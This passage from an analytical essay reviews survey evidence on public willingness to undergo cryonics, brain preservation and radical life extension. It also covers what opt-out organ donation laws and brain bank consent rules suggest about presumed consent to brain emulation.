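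The most popular condition for signing up was being able to specify the circumstances of revival, chosen by 44%, followed by a price equal to cremation, at 37%. Participants in the Nottingham study of uploading were similarly worried about what other people might do to them, so a say in when and how their emulations are started may matter more to potential donors than a lower price.

### Dislike without a wish to ban

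Many people don't want cryonics. In the American survey, 29% agreed that death is natural and should not be avoided, and these people were less interested in signing up. Darwin, who has often asked people whether they want much longer lives, believes those who say no. He thinks people who spend most of their days obeying a boss see little appeal in living that way for centuries more.

People who dislike cryonics rarely want to stop others from using it. Only 3% of Gillett and colleagues' respondents called cryonics immoral, and 4% thought it should be illegal, while 59% disagreed with a ban and 36% were unsure. Some respondents overestimated public opposition, with 14% believing that most people would support a ban. Badger's respondents were more critical. On average, they only slightly disagreed that cryonics was "unnatural, selfish, and immoral", and their answers varied enough that a sizeable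 minority must have agreed.

For plans that need ten donors and a tolerant public, the 4% figure matters more than the tiny number of members. It calls for some caution, because the sample was young and comfortable with technology, and more than a third had no firm view, so a campaign might sway them. Cryonics also has very little effect on bystanders, whereas 100,000 emulations might compete with them for jobs.

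### Darwin's case against the product

Darwin, a cryonics veteran, wrote his essay after the death of Robert Ettinger, whose 1962 book launched the movement. He complains that public relations experts had told cryonicists for decades that better marketing would bring in customers. He argues that the public understands the offer well enough and has sensible reasons to turn it down, because nobody has shown that cryonics works, it costs a great deal, and many people find it disgusting. He estimates that even if the method is sound, a member has at most a one in three chance of reaching preservation with an intact brain, because so many people die alone, have an autopsy or develop dementia first. Saul Kent, another pioneer, had already called cryonics "a bad product" in an essay that Badger discusses, and wanted the money spent on research.

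The surveys support Darwin's view of publicity. Americans were much more likely than Germans to have heard of cryonics (75% against 47%), but similar shares of the two samples expressed moderate interest (20% and 24%). The samples and questions differed, but if awareness were the main obstacle, one would expect clearly higher interest in the United States.

Darwin's comparison with cancer surgery is weaker. He points out that most patients with advanced head and neck cancer refuse a disfiguring operation that offers about a 5% chance of long-term survival, even though they will certainly die without it. If people refuse a proven treatment, it is no surprise that they refuse an unproven one. But the surgery causes terrible suffering to a living patient, whereas most of the cryonics procedure happens to someone who can no longer feel it. The expense and family conflict that come with cryonics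 are real burdens, but of a different kind.

The quality of the product also can't explain why so many enthusiasts fail to sign up. They have mostly accepted the case for cryonics, and procrastination probably accounts for much of their delay. Darwin's argument fits the general public better than people already close to the movement.

### What doctors and neuroscientists think

Experts are more open to preservation than its reputation suggests. For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie recruited 334 US doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online community that verifies its members' credentials, and paid them $28 or $43 each. The invitation named the topic, so interested doctors may have been more likely to accept. As in the American public survey, the researchers had a stake in the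 subject, since Kendziorra sells preservation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death.

Revival seemed plausible to 27.9% of doctors and implausible to 47.0%. The doctors gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future. That estimate applies only to a hypothetical patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed an intact brain down to the synapses and the distribution of key molecules.

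The scenario assumes that preservation has gone extremely well. Multiplying 25.5% by Darwin's one in three gives about 8.5%, and a customer would still have to allow for the chance that the storage company fails or that nobody develops a way to revive her. The paper compares 25.5% with the 22.0% of people who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. This comparison is too generous, because doctors have seen many resuscitated patients recover and nobody has yet recovered from preservation. The researchers acknowledge that the two figures involve different kinds of uncertainty.

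The estimates varied little between specialties. Zeleznikow-Johnston's own account, *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, reports medians of 20% to 30% in every specialty, with neurosurgeons slightly more optimistic and palliative care doctors slightly more pessimistic, but the groups were too small to compare reliably.

Doctors were much more willing to permit preservation than to believe in it. For patients who combine it with assisted dying, 68% thought it should be legal to begin preservation once the patient is legally dead, and 11.4% thought it should not. Asked about a dying patient who found the prospect of preservation comforting, 58.1% agreed that discussing it and helping with access could be part of compassionate care, while 20.1% disagreed. In their comments, some doctors supported a patient's right to choose preservation but worried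 that only the rich would be able to afford it.

In an earlier survey by the same three researchers, cited in the physician paper, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that current methods under ideal conditions preserve a brain well enough for at least one potential method of revival. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the gap between this figure and the physicians' 25.5% may not reflect a real difference between the professions.

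### Whether endorsement or lower prices raise enrolment

No provider is known to have run a proper experiment on either. Expert approval looks like a weak motive in the surveys. Badger's respondents leaned towards disagreeing that a recommendation from their physician would make them more favourable (3.26), and disagreed more firmly about admired celebrities (4.09). In the American survey, however, 29% named the lack of recommendations from scientists and doctors as one of the biggest problems with cryonics. The physician results came out in May 2026, too late to have influenced the membership figures above.

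Alcor has credited part of its growth to its association with well-known futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, but that growth has been slow. Alcor's own statistics list 1,287 fully funded members at the end of 2019, and a later edition lists 1,397 two years later, an increase of about 4% a year. In February 2022 Alcor relaunched itself with its *50th anniversary business model* (2022), and people can now become basic members entirely online. By February 2025 it had 1,442 funded members, an increase of about 1% a year.

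Some members die and become patients, which lowers the count. But even if every new patient had been a member, Alcor would have added about 33 people a year after 2021, compared with about 62 a year before. Easier paperwork did not produce a surge, though it may have prevented a worse decline or attracted people who haven't yet arranged funding.

Price does not seem to be the main barrier either. The Cryonics Institute charges $28,000 for a whole body, about an eighth of Alcor's price, but has only 38% more members. The comparison is imperfect because Alcor includes a standby team, but if price were the main barrier, the Institute should have attracted far more than 2,000 people in nearly fifty years.

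The best counterexample is Tomorrow Biostasis, which started in 2020 and had over 750 members by March 2024, more than half as many as Alcor had gained in five decades. It charges about as much as Alcor, so low prices can't explain its growth. Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, written by an Alcor member, praises Tomorrow's customer service. The company also entered a European market with little competition. Discounts do seem to attract a few people. The company's website, Tomorrow.bio, has listed an offer of 50 memberships with half-price fees for life as sold out. In November 2026, Tomorrow.bio's *Giveaway* offered five lifetime memberships worth €15,000 each, which suggests that the company doesn't have millions of willing customers.

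### Cryonicists as brain donors

A small emulation project could recruit from the people who have already enrolled in cryonics, which most survey respondents never do. Many of them have relevant skills. In the survey of 244 enthusiasts, about 31% of degrees were in computer science, and respondents ranked advanced AI high among the threats they feared. Such people might well agree to be emulated for the sake of AI safety, but the group is 85% male and would represent humanity poorly.

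Few usable brains would be available. The American total rose from about 516 in early 2025 to 566 in October 2026, or roughly 30 a year. If a third of these people reached preservation with their brains intact, as Darwin's most optimistic figure implies, a project would have about ten suitable brains a year. That would be enough if any ten donors would do, but a project that needed outstanding AI researchers might have to wait decades for ten of them to die.

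## Radical life extension: how the question changes the answer

People may reject cryonics because they dislike the method or because they don't want to live centuries longer. Polls on radical life extension, meaning treatments that would let people live decades or more beyond today's normal lifespan, measure the desire for longer life separately. The share of people who want to live to about 120 or beyond ranges from under a tenth to four-fifths, depending on the question.

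### Pew's survey in 2013

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone between 21 March and 8 April 2013. Interviewers described new medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live decades longer, to at least 120. 51% of respondents said the treatments would be bad for society, and 41% said they would be good. 56% would not want the treatments themselves and 38% would, but 68% thought that most people would want them.

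More than half of the respondents had never heard of the idea, and 56% of this group called it bad for society while 38% called it good. Those who had heard at least a little about it were evenly split (47% to 46%) and were more likely to want the treatments (45% against 32%). As with the doctors who knew more about preservation, the causation could run either way.

Earlier in the same interviews, before mentioning the treatments, Pew Research Center asked people how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90, and only 9% named an age above 100. Many people who would accept treatment to reach 120 therefore don't think of an age that high when they choose their own number. They probably start from the lifespans they have seen and add a few good years.

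Pew Research Center (2025) put almost the same question to 8,750 adults in September 2025, and the median was again 90. The average fell from 103 to 91, probably because the 2025 questionnaire accepted no answer above 200, which limited the effect of extreme answers, rather than because people had lost interest. The share naming an age above 120 was 5%, compared with 4% in 2013.

### Polls that offered better terms

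Pew did not specify what people's health would be like after the treatments, so respondents could imagine spending the forty extra years in poor health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) reports two online surveys in which the extra years came with guaranteed good health. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with the same guarantee in Singapore, where student interviewers went door to door. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* (Milova) reports a YouGov poll in which people could choose between living forever and just living longer.

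In early 2025 an amateur pollster paid a commercial service to ask Americans about immortality, then weighted the results to match the census. The service's respondents answer surveys for gift cards. The newest poll comes from National Geographic, which commissioned the agency FINN Partners to survey 1,000 adults. In *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, McKeever (2026) paraphrases the poll's questions instead of printing them in full.

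| Poll | Who answered | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2,012 US adults, spring 2013 | Treatments to reach at least 120 | 38% would want them |
| Donner and colleagues | 1,000 people online, published 2016 | Age 85, 120, 150 or no limit, with a youthful mind and body | 80% chose 120 or more, including 42% who chose no limit |
| Donner and colleagues | 1,500 people online, published 2016 | Life to 120 or longer | 74% with guaranteed health, 57% without |
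| YouGov, in Milova | About 1,200 Americans, November 2018 | Forever, longer than normal, or no longer than normal | 19%, 42% and 23% |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 2,003 Singapore adults, summer 2024 | Five age ranges, with optimal health throughout | About 65% chose 60 to 90, about 8% more than 120 |
| Amateur poll | A few hundred Americans, early 2025 | Living forever in perfect health and youth, free to change one's mind | 66% yes, 14% no |
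| McKeever | 1,000 US adults, published August 2026 | Pausing one's biological age at a chosen year | 61% would |

### Guaranteed health

Donner and colleagues asked the same 1,000 people how long they would want to live if their mind and body both stayed young, if only their mind did, and if only their body did. About 65% wanted to live only to 85 if just one stayed young. Seven in ten of that group chose 120 or more if both did.

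This comparison exaggerates the effect of adding a promise of health to an ordinary question, because the less attractive futures described a sound mind in a failing body, or the reverse, rather than leaving health unspecified. The survey of 1,500 people compared guaranteed health with no guarantee and found a difference of 17 percentage points. That effect is large, but the abstract's phrase "an order of magnitude" doesn't describe it fairly.

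Temple and Underwood found a bigger jump in a small school project, *Inquiry Into Which Area of the Life Extension Debate is Most Effective*. Of about 85 pupils near London, 39% wanted to live past 120, and 80% did once the question specified health and vitality. The pupils answered the two versions back to back, so they could easily see what had changed.

The Singapore result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people refuse long lives only because they fear frailty. Rosenthal and colleagues modelled their question on the American one and promised optimal physical and mental health forever, yet most people still chose an ordinary lifespan. Part of the difference may come from the answer options. Donner and colleagues offered nothing between 85 and 120, so anyone who hoped for 100 had to round up or down. But no more than about 35% of the Singapore sample chose anything above 90, so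 rounding can't explain most of the gap. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest culture as a reason. Survey method may also contribute, because door-to-door interviews reach people who would never join an online panel.

In the National Geographic poll, 64% of respondents would choose a shorter life free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with frailty. This is compatible with 61% wanting to pause their biological age, since a pause would prevent the decline.

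### Forever, or just longer

The 2018 American poll suggests that most people who want more life don't want an endless one. In the poll, 42% chose a longer life, more than twice as many as chose to live forever. If the poll had asked only a yes-or-no question about living forever, some of that 42% would probably have said yes, particularly if they could stop living whenever they liked.

British polls show a similar pattern. In 2018, YouGov found that 17% of Britons wanted to live forever, 24% wanted to live past 100 but not forever, and 40% didn't want to live past 100. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* reports that 45% of men and 37% of women said yes when asked simply whether they would like to live forever. The questions differed in other ways too, but an intermediate option seems to attract many people who would otherwise choose to live forever.

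Respondents care about being able to end an extended life, but how this affects the figures is unknown. *If Death Were Optional, Would You Still Choose It?* describes a YouGov chat poll, open to anyone, in which most participants liked the idea of a long, healthy life but wanted to be able to end it. The Nottingham participants who preferred a fixed extension of life to immortality had similar worries. The amateur pollster wanted to say that people could die at any time, but the polling company objected, so the final wording said only that they could change their minds if they got bored. Nobody seems to have tested this by offering immortality to two random groups and giving only one the option to end it.

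### What randomised experiments have found

Comparing separate polls can't isolate the effect of one phrase, because the samples and the rest of the wording also differ. Before its main survey, Pew Research Center randomly assigned 619 internet users to two versions of a question, one that mentioned living to at least 120 and one that gave no age. Pew's methodology appendix doesn't report the result.

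The best randomised evidence is on a related subject, human enhancement. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, surveyed 5,556 Americans in October 2025. Each read about one technology, such as gene editing to slow the ageing of the skin or to strengthen the immune system. Some descriptions said the technology would restore people to normal, and others said it would enhance them beyond normal. About 53% of respondents said they would use the technology they read about. Describing it as an enhancement rather than a restoration lowered this share by about five percentage points, as much as describing its side effects as severe rather than mild.

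Five points is far less than the differences between life-extension polls. But Immordino and colleagues also found that better terms did not persuade some people. Those who declined could say how large a benefit would change their minds (up to ten extra healthy years in the health scenarios, a pay rise in the work scenarios) or tick a box to refuse whatever the benefit. Across both types of scenario, about 28% of respondents refused whatever the benefit. The enhancement wording increased this share by about nine points, while severe side effects increased it by only 3.5. Making a technology safer would probably do little to persuade these people.

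### Judging for oneself and for society

In Pew's 2013 survey, whether people wanted the treatments for themselves mostly matched whether they thought the treatments would be good for society. Of those who thought they would be good for society, 71% wanted them, compared with 13% of those who thought they would be bad. About 10% of all respondents thought the treatments would be good for society but didn't want them, and about 7% wanted them despite thinking they would be bad for society.

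The bigger gap was between what people wanted and what they thought others wanted. Donner and colleagues suggest that respondents may have expected others to stay healthier in old age than they would themselves, and may also have thought they were unusually content with a normal lifespan.

Other studies have found that people's support for life extension can be stronger or weaker than their wish for it themselves. In an Australian study that Temple and Underwood summarise, 65% supported life-extension research but only 35% would use the technology. Most of the British pupils wanted a long healthy life for themselves, but more of them viewed life extension negatively overall than positively. Donner and colleagues proposed asking Pew's question about society with youthful health guaranteed, but no poll described here has done so. The answers would show whether that guarantee changes social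 judgements as much as personal ones.

Even the word "benefit" makes a difference. In Pew's 2013 survey, 41% called life to 120 a good thing and 51% called it a bad thing. In the National Geographic poll, 41% also thought society would benefit if people could live beyond 150, but only a quarter disagreed. A person can expect some benefit from longer lives and still think they would do more harm than good.

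Only about 6% of Immordino and colleagues' American respondents wanted to ban enhancement completely, while 44% wanted strict regulation. Most of those who would never use the technology didn't want to forbid it to others. Support for a ban was higher in a 2005 study of adults in England and Wales. According to Temple and Underwood, it found that 37% would ban gene therapies to slow ageing and 30% would make them freely available. The American scale had several levels of regulation short of a ban, which may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen prohibition.

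### Age, sex and religion

Younger people are slightly more interested in life extension. In Pew's 2013 survey, 42% of adults under 50 wanted the treatments, compared with 34% of older adults. Yet adults under 30 gave a lower ideal lifespan than their elders, with a median of 85, perhaps because 90 seems older to younger people.

Men were more likely than women to want the treatments (43% against 34%), though both were about equally likely to think them good for society. Lifshin, Helm and colleagues investigated whether religion explains the difference in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*. Lifshin told PsyPost's *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women* (2020) that religion explains only a small part. Women's less positive attitudes to science explain more. Interest in science was also the main predictor of who changed their answer when Donner and colleagues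 added a guarantee of health to the question.

Black and Hispanic Americans were more interested in radical life extension than white Americans (46% in each group, against 34%). This gap was larger than most of the survey's gaps between religious and secular people. White evangelicals were among the least interested, at 28%, and those who attended church weekly were even less interested. But belief in God and frequency of prayer made little difference in the population as a whole, and YouGov found almost no gap between religious and non-religious Britons.

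People who believed in life after death were slightly more likely than non-believers to call the treatments good for society (43% against 37%). In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, however, believers approved of uploading less than non-believers did. Religious people may therefore object to something about uploading other than the extra years, such as moving a mind into a machine.

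### Objections, and attempts to answer them

Overpopulation is a common worry. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents thought that longer lives would strain natural resources. If annual births stayed the same, the population would eventually equal annual births times the average lifespan, so raising that lifespan from 80 to 120 years would increase the population by half. Births would have to fall by a third to offset this.

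People seem to accept fewer births in theory. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports an unpublished survey in which 198 Britons chose between imaginary worlds. In one comparison, 69% preferred a world of two million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. The preference for longer lives weakened at around 150 years. But only 20% of Americans in the National Geographic poll would accept stricter limits on having children in return for lifespans beyond 120.

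The worry about inequality is mostly about access. In 2013, 79% of respondents thought everyone should be able to get the treatments, but 66% expected only the wealthy to have them. Subsidies could address this objection, though 62% in the National Geographic poll opposed government funding for longevity research until everyone had basic healthcare.

Boredom would mainly affect the person whose life is extended, and a right to stop extending it would ease much of that concern. The feeling that longer lives are unnatural, shared by 58% of Pew's respondents, is harder to address. In a survey of 911 younger and older adults summarised by *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, two of the strongest predictors of refusing the technology were concern about naturalness and expecting it to be bad for oneself.

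The evidence on whether answering the objections changes minds is weak. When the amateur pollster asked a version of the immortality question in which overpopulation and inequality had been solved, support barely changed. These objections may not be people's real reasons, but the question asked what respondents would choose for themselves, and one extra person living forever would hardly affect the population. Asking whether everyone should have the option would be a better test.

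Temple and Underwood showed each pupil one of three 15-minute videos, on the science of life extension, its ethics, or its social and personal effects. About four in five said their attitude hadn't changed. Seven of the 77 who answered afterwards moved from a negative view to a positive one, and four moved the other way. Five of the seven had watched the science video. After the ethics video, three pupils turned against life extension and one turned in favour, perhaps because it presented arguments on both sides. The groups had 20 to 29 pupils each and there was no comparison group, so these results are too weak to support a communication strategy.

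### What carries over to uploading

An emulation wouldn't get arthritis, and its life would have no biological limit. A survey that described uploading in those terms would probably get more favourable answers than one that mentioned only a computer. But respondents would also have to be told that the emulation worked properly, and nobody could honestly promise that to the first volunteers.

Life extension also lets people keep the bodies they have. The amateur pollster found that 66% would choose endless youth, but only 27% favoured being preserved after death, even if they could be revived a few decades later to live forever. Fewer still, 23%, favoured a cheap and safe way to change one's appearance at will. The questions differed in several respects, but the answers suggest that many people who want perpetual youth want it in a familiar form. The 66% figure is therefore a poor forecast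 of demand for uploading.

The overpopulation objection would take a different form. Emulations need electricity and hardware instead of food and farmland, but an operator could add 10,000 of them in an afternoon, so limits on births would not control their numbers.

The freedom to stop would also be harder to guarantee for an emulation. Someone taking an anti-ageing drug could stop taking it, but an emulation might need the computer operator's permission to shut down, and the operator could restart it from a saved copy.

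## Organ donation: what a change of default does

Enrolling in cryonics takes a decision and a good deal of paperwork. A law could instead have hospitals preserve the brain of everyone who had not objected. Organ donation is the best guide to what such a law would do, because it is the best-studied case of a default deciding what happens to a body after death. A person who says nothing counts as refusing under an opt-in default and as agreeing under an opt-out default, also called presumed or deemed consent. Several countries have switched from one default to the other, and researchers have checked whether the switch produced more donors.

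### The 2003 findings

Much of the enthusiasm for opt-out laws goes back to a 2003 article by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) calls the article seminal. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, some that residents were donors unless they opted out, and the rest had to choose without a default. Everyone could pick either status with a mouse click. Under opt-in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default.

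Most people agreed to donate when they had to choose, so the opt-out default came close to what people wanted, while the opt-in default registered fewer donors than were willing. This reasoning would not justify a default that most people would reject if asked.

Johnson and Goldstein suggested three reasons why defaults matter. Changing one's status takes effort, including the unpleasant task of thinking about one's own death. People may also take the default as official advice. And people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so they focus on what they would give up by leaving their current status. Changing status in the experiment took only a click, so the effort of filling in forms can't explain the result, but the experiment doesn't show how much each of the other influences contributed.

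The gap between real countries was even wider. In four European countries with opt-in rules, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of people had agreed to donate. In seven with opt-out rules, between 86% (Sweden) and almost 100% (Austria) counted as consenting. But Austrians counted as consenting unless they had filed an objection, even if they had never heard of the rule.

Actual donation differed much less than consent rates, which were about six times as high under opt-out. Johnson and Goldstein compared a slightly larger group of countries from 1991 to 2001, controlling for religion, education and transplant facilities. They estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of 16%.

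### Following countries through a switch

Countries with opt-out laws may also have better hospitals or more fatal road accidents, and statistical controls rarely capture every difference. Comparing a country with itself before and after a switch avoids much of this problem.

Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, examined the switch to an opt-out default in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year. After allowing for that trend and the pandemic, the researchers estimated that the switch lowered the odds by 1.7%, with a 95% interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. They found no delayed benefit either. The interval is consistent with a small gain but not with one of 16%. However, they could include only five of the 39 opt-out countries they identified, mainly because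 the others had switched before good records began, and an average across countries may not show a gain in one of them.

Güntürkün and colleagues compared 18 places that kept opt-in with six that switched to opt-out between 2005 and 2021: Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland. The switch added an estimated 1.2 deceased donors per million people, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. It also reduced living donors by 4.6 per million, or 29%. The researchers think people come to believe an opt-out law has solved the shortage. In their surveys and experiments, people who believed this were less willing to give an organ to a friend or stranger.

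That can't be the whole explanation. Altruistic donors of this kind made up only 10% of living kidney donors in the United Kingdom in 2019–20, so living donation would have fallen by only about a tenth if all had withdrawn. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, suggest that relatives have less reason to give a kidney when more organs come from the dead. They attribute half of the difference in living donation between opt-in and opt-out countries to this effect. But their explanation requires a real increase in organs from the dead, which studies of switches to opt-out have not clearly found.

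In an earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum were more favourable to presumed consent, though they called the policy one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that previous before-and-after studies did not account for donation rates that were rising anyway.

### Wales, England, the Netherlands and Chile

Wales produced the most encouraging early result. It switched to an opt-out system in December 2015, and by 2018 its donors had risen from 18.0 to 28.9 per million people, according to *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*. In England, which still had an opt-in law, they rose from 20.0 to 24.3. Wales has only about 3.1 million people, so this meant an increase from roughly 56 donors a year to 90. The Welsh consent rate reached 61.0% in the first 18 months, according to *Process evaluation of specialist nurse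 implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation*, but this was a recovery from an unusual low of 45.8%, and the rest of the United Kingdom reached 63.1% without a new law.

England switched to opt-out consent in May 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting intensive care. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of families who agreed to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law probably did not cause the fall in consent. Public opinion of the National Health Service worsened over the same period, and Jansen and colleagues found that family consent tended to fall as opinion worsened.

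The Netherlands asked every adult to register a choice and recorded "no objection" for those who didn't reply. By January 2026 the register showed 34% yes, 24% no objection and 31% no, with 11% leaving the decision to relatives or another person. The families doctors approached agreed more often than before (56% in 2025, up from 42% in 2019), but doctors no longer approached many families of people who had registered a no. Consent as a share of all potential donors stayed at about 35%. The number of donors still reached a record 360 in 2024. Jansen and colleagues attribute the growth partly to donation after euthanasia and better ways of keeping organs usable.

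Chile had 92 organ donors in 2010, the fewest in 15 years, after it switched to presumed consent that January, according to *Increasing organ donation by presumed consent and allocation priority*. The law may explain little of the fall, because an earthquake destroyed hospital facilities in February and donation had been declining since 2007. But in December 2011, opt-outs amounted to 37% of identity card and driving licence renewals.

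### Families, hospitals and protest

Doctors in most opt-out systems still consult the family, and relatives can usually stop a donation. English law expects relatives to support the dead person's decision, but in recent years they have refused in more than half of deemed-consent cases. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, argue that the law tries to respect both the donor's decision and the family's right to override it, but fails to do either.

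Relatives learn little about a person's wishes from the fact that the person did not opt out. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people treated a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite American figures in which the rate of organ recovery from medically suitable, brain-dead patients was 33 to 44 percentage points higher among those who had registered as donors. Registered donors probably also have families more sympathetic to donation, so the effect of registration itself may be smaller than this difference.

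Hospital organisation matters too. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, adopted an opt-out law in 1979, but donation began to rise only about ten years later, after it set up a network of transplant coordinators and trained staff. Iceland is better evidence that an opt-out law can raise donation. It switched to opt-out in 2018 and had one of the world's highest donation rates by 2022, but its population is so small that a few more donors can change its ranking.

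Some people opt out in protest. *If I donate my organs it's a gift, if you take them it's theft* cites earlier research that found fears of government control helped to reverse Brazil's opt-out law. Among potential donors in Dutch intensive care, the share registered as refusing donation rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Not all of these refusals were protests, since the new opt-out system asked many people for the first time.

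### From the register to the operating theatre

The Dutch figures show how these effects can cancel out. The table follows 1,000 potential donors before and after a change of default. The numbers in each category approximate those in Dutch intensive care units in 2019 and 2025. The rates of family agreement are assumptions, chosen to fit the finding that families generally support a registered yes but refuse more than half the time when the register shows only "no objection".

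| Register entry | People before | People after | Families who agree | Donations agreed before | Donations agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 210 | 280 | 80% | 168 | 224 |
| No objection | 0 | 200 | 45% | 0 | 90 |
| Left to relatives | 70 | 70 | 40% | 28 | 28 |
| Not registered | 520 | 60 | 30% | 156 | 18 |
| No | 200 | 390 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 352 | 360 |

The number of people who registered consent more than doubles, from 210 to 480, but families agree to only eight more donations. If four in five agreed donations go ahead and each donor provides three transplants, transplants rise from about 845 to 864, or 2%. Among people who had not registered a no, the rate of family agreement rises from 44% to 59%, so quoting only that figure could make the policy look much more successful than it is.

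The result depends mostly on the 190 additional people who register a refusal. If they had stayed silent and been counted as not objecting, their families would have agreed to about 86 more donations, and the total would have risen by 27%. Asking everybody respects people's wishes better than relying on silence, but it also gives more people a chance to refuse.

### Why present defaults leave out the brain

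England's opt-out law does not cover brains. The UK government's *Organs and tissues to be excluded from the opt-out organ donation system* lists the brain and spinal cord, along with faces and hands, among the parts that need explicit permission. The government reasoned that people might not think about novel or rare transplants when deciding whether to donate. They are probably even less likely to think about emulation.

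Brains would not automatically come under the default if the technology became ordinary. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the regulations (2020) says that a transplant may cease to be novel and still require express consent. The government also kept express consent for cells used in certain advanced medicines, although more than half of respondents to its consultation wanted them included in the default. It did so partly because pharmaceutical companies could use the cells for profit. A company that rented out emulations would raise the same concern.

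The law is strictest about reproduction. After members of the public asked for more protection, the government made clear that deemed consent would never cover reproductive organs, and a separate law governs sperm and eggs. Sperm and eggs are a closer comparison with an emulation than a kidney is, because using them can bring somebody into existence. Deemed consent in England also covers only transplantation, not research, so a brain-scanning project would need express consent anyway.

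A programme could not simply take the brains of existing organ donors either. Of England's 1,207 deceased donors in 2025, 529 had died through loss of brain function. Bolcato, Poloni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain donation rules in Italy and worldwide* that such patients can give organs but not a usable brain.

### Brain banks and medical schools

Brain banks, which store brains for medical research, generally require informed consent. In some countries, relatives can give it after the death if the person had not clearly objected. Britain's 1961 law on human tissue accepted a lack of objection. The 2004 law that replaced it required explicit consent, and Parliament later relaxed that requirement for routine transplants but not for research.

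Whole-body donation has followed a similar path. Jones (2025), in *The rise of informed consent and retreat from dependence upon unclaimed bodies*, describes how anatomists came to rely less on unclaimed bodies, a change reinforced by scandals over retained organs. In Britain, people must consent to donation themselves before they die, and relatives cannot consent for them, according to *Variability in UK Body Donation Information*. But unclaimed bodies are still the main source for dissection and surgical training worldwide, as Bolcato and colleagues note.

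Requiring explicit consent keeps enrolment in brain donation low, but not necessarily because people dislike the idea. Sweeney, Rush and colleagues surveyed 237 Australians for *A Survey of Community Perceptions on Brain Donation for Research* (2025), 12 of them already enrolled as brain donors. Of the other 225, 45% definitely wanted to donate their brains, 39% would consider it and only 4% ruled it out. Support among Australians overall is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through Facebook and the newsletters of a brain bank's partners, and three-quarters of the respondents were registered organ donors, compared with 36% of Australians.

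Among the 170 respondents who had registered to donate organs or their whole body, half had assumed that organ registration included the brain. One respondent, worried about having her brain transplanted into a sheep, said, "Specifics matter with brains." If people who registered misunderstood what they had agreed to, a government could hardly assume that people who did nothing had understood a law on emulation.

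Families' support or objections also strongly affected whether a brain donation went ahead, according to the systematic review *Why people donate their brain to science*, and some donors resented this. *Consent for Brain Tissue Donation after Intracerebral Haemorrhage* found that relatives of stroke patients sometimes refused because they did not know what the patient would have wanted.

Brain banks aim to collect a brain within 24 hours of death, and one in Arizona has a median of 2.7 hours. Preservation for later revival should ideally start within minutes, so if the default still required staff to find the family and talk to them, it would usually start too late.

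### Silence as consent to being emulated

Presumed consent might cover only brain preservation, or it might also allow someone to scan the brain and run the emulation. The case for presuming consent is much stronger for preservation. If a hospital preserves the brain of a woman who would have refused, her family can still bury it later, but nobody can recover the brain of a woman who was buried and would have wanted preservation. Presuming consent would also help people who want preservation but keep putting off the forms.

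The argument depends on how likely a silent person is to have wanted the procedure, and on how bad each mistake would be. Let *q* be the probability that she would have wanted it, *G* the benefit to her if she would, and *H* the harm to her if she would not. Presuming consent does her more good than harm, on average, if:

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *H*, which means *q* > *H* / (*G* + *H*)

If wrongly preserving someone does a tenth as much harm as rightly preserving her does good, presuming consent is better for her when *q* exceeds about 9%. Running an emulation could do far more harm, because a conscious mind might spend years in a life it hated. If *H* is three times *G*, *q* has to exceed 75%, but only 38% of the second Nottingham sample said they would upload.

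The formula leaves out the cost to everyone else. At the $45,000 that one American provider charges, preserving the brains of the roughly 600,000 people who die in Britain each year would cost $27 billion annually. The price per brain would presumably fall at that scale, but a transplant helps a patient immediately, while taxpayers would have to pay to store brains for decades without knowing whether anyone could use them.

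The strongest reason against presuming consent to emulation is that an emulation, unlike a kidney, would have interests. Someone who becomes an organ donor by mistake is dead and can't suffer from it, but an emulation could be frightened or miserable. If the emulation is a different person from the donor, even her explicit consent might not determine what others may do to it, and her failure to object would be an even weaker justification.

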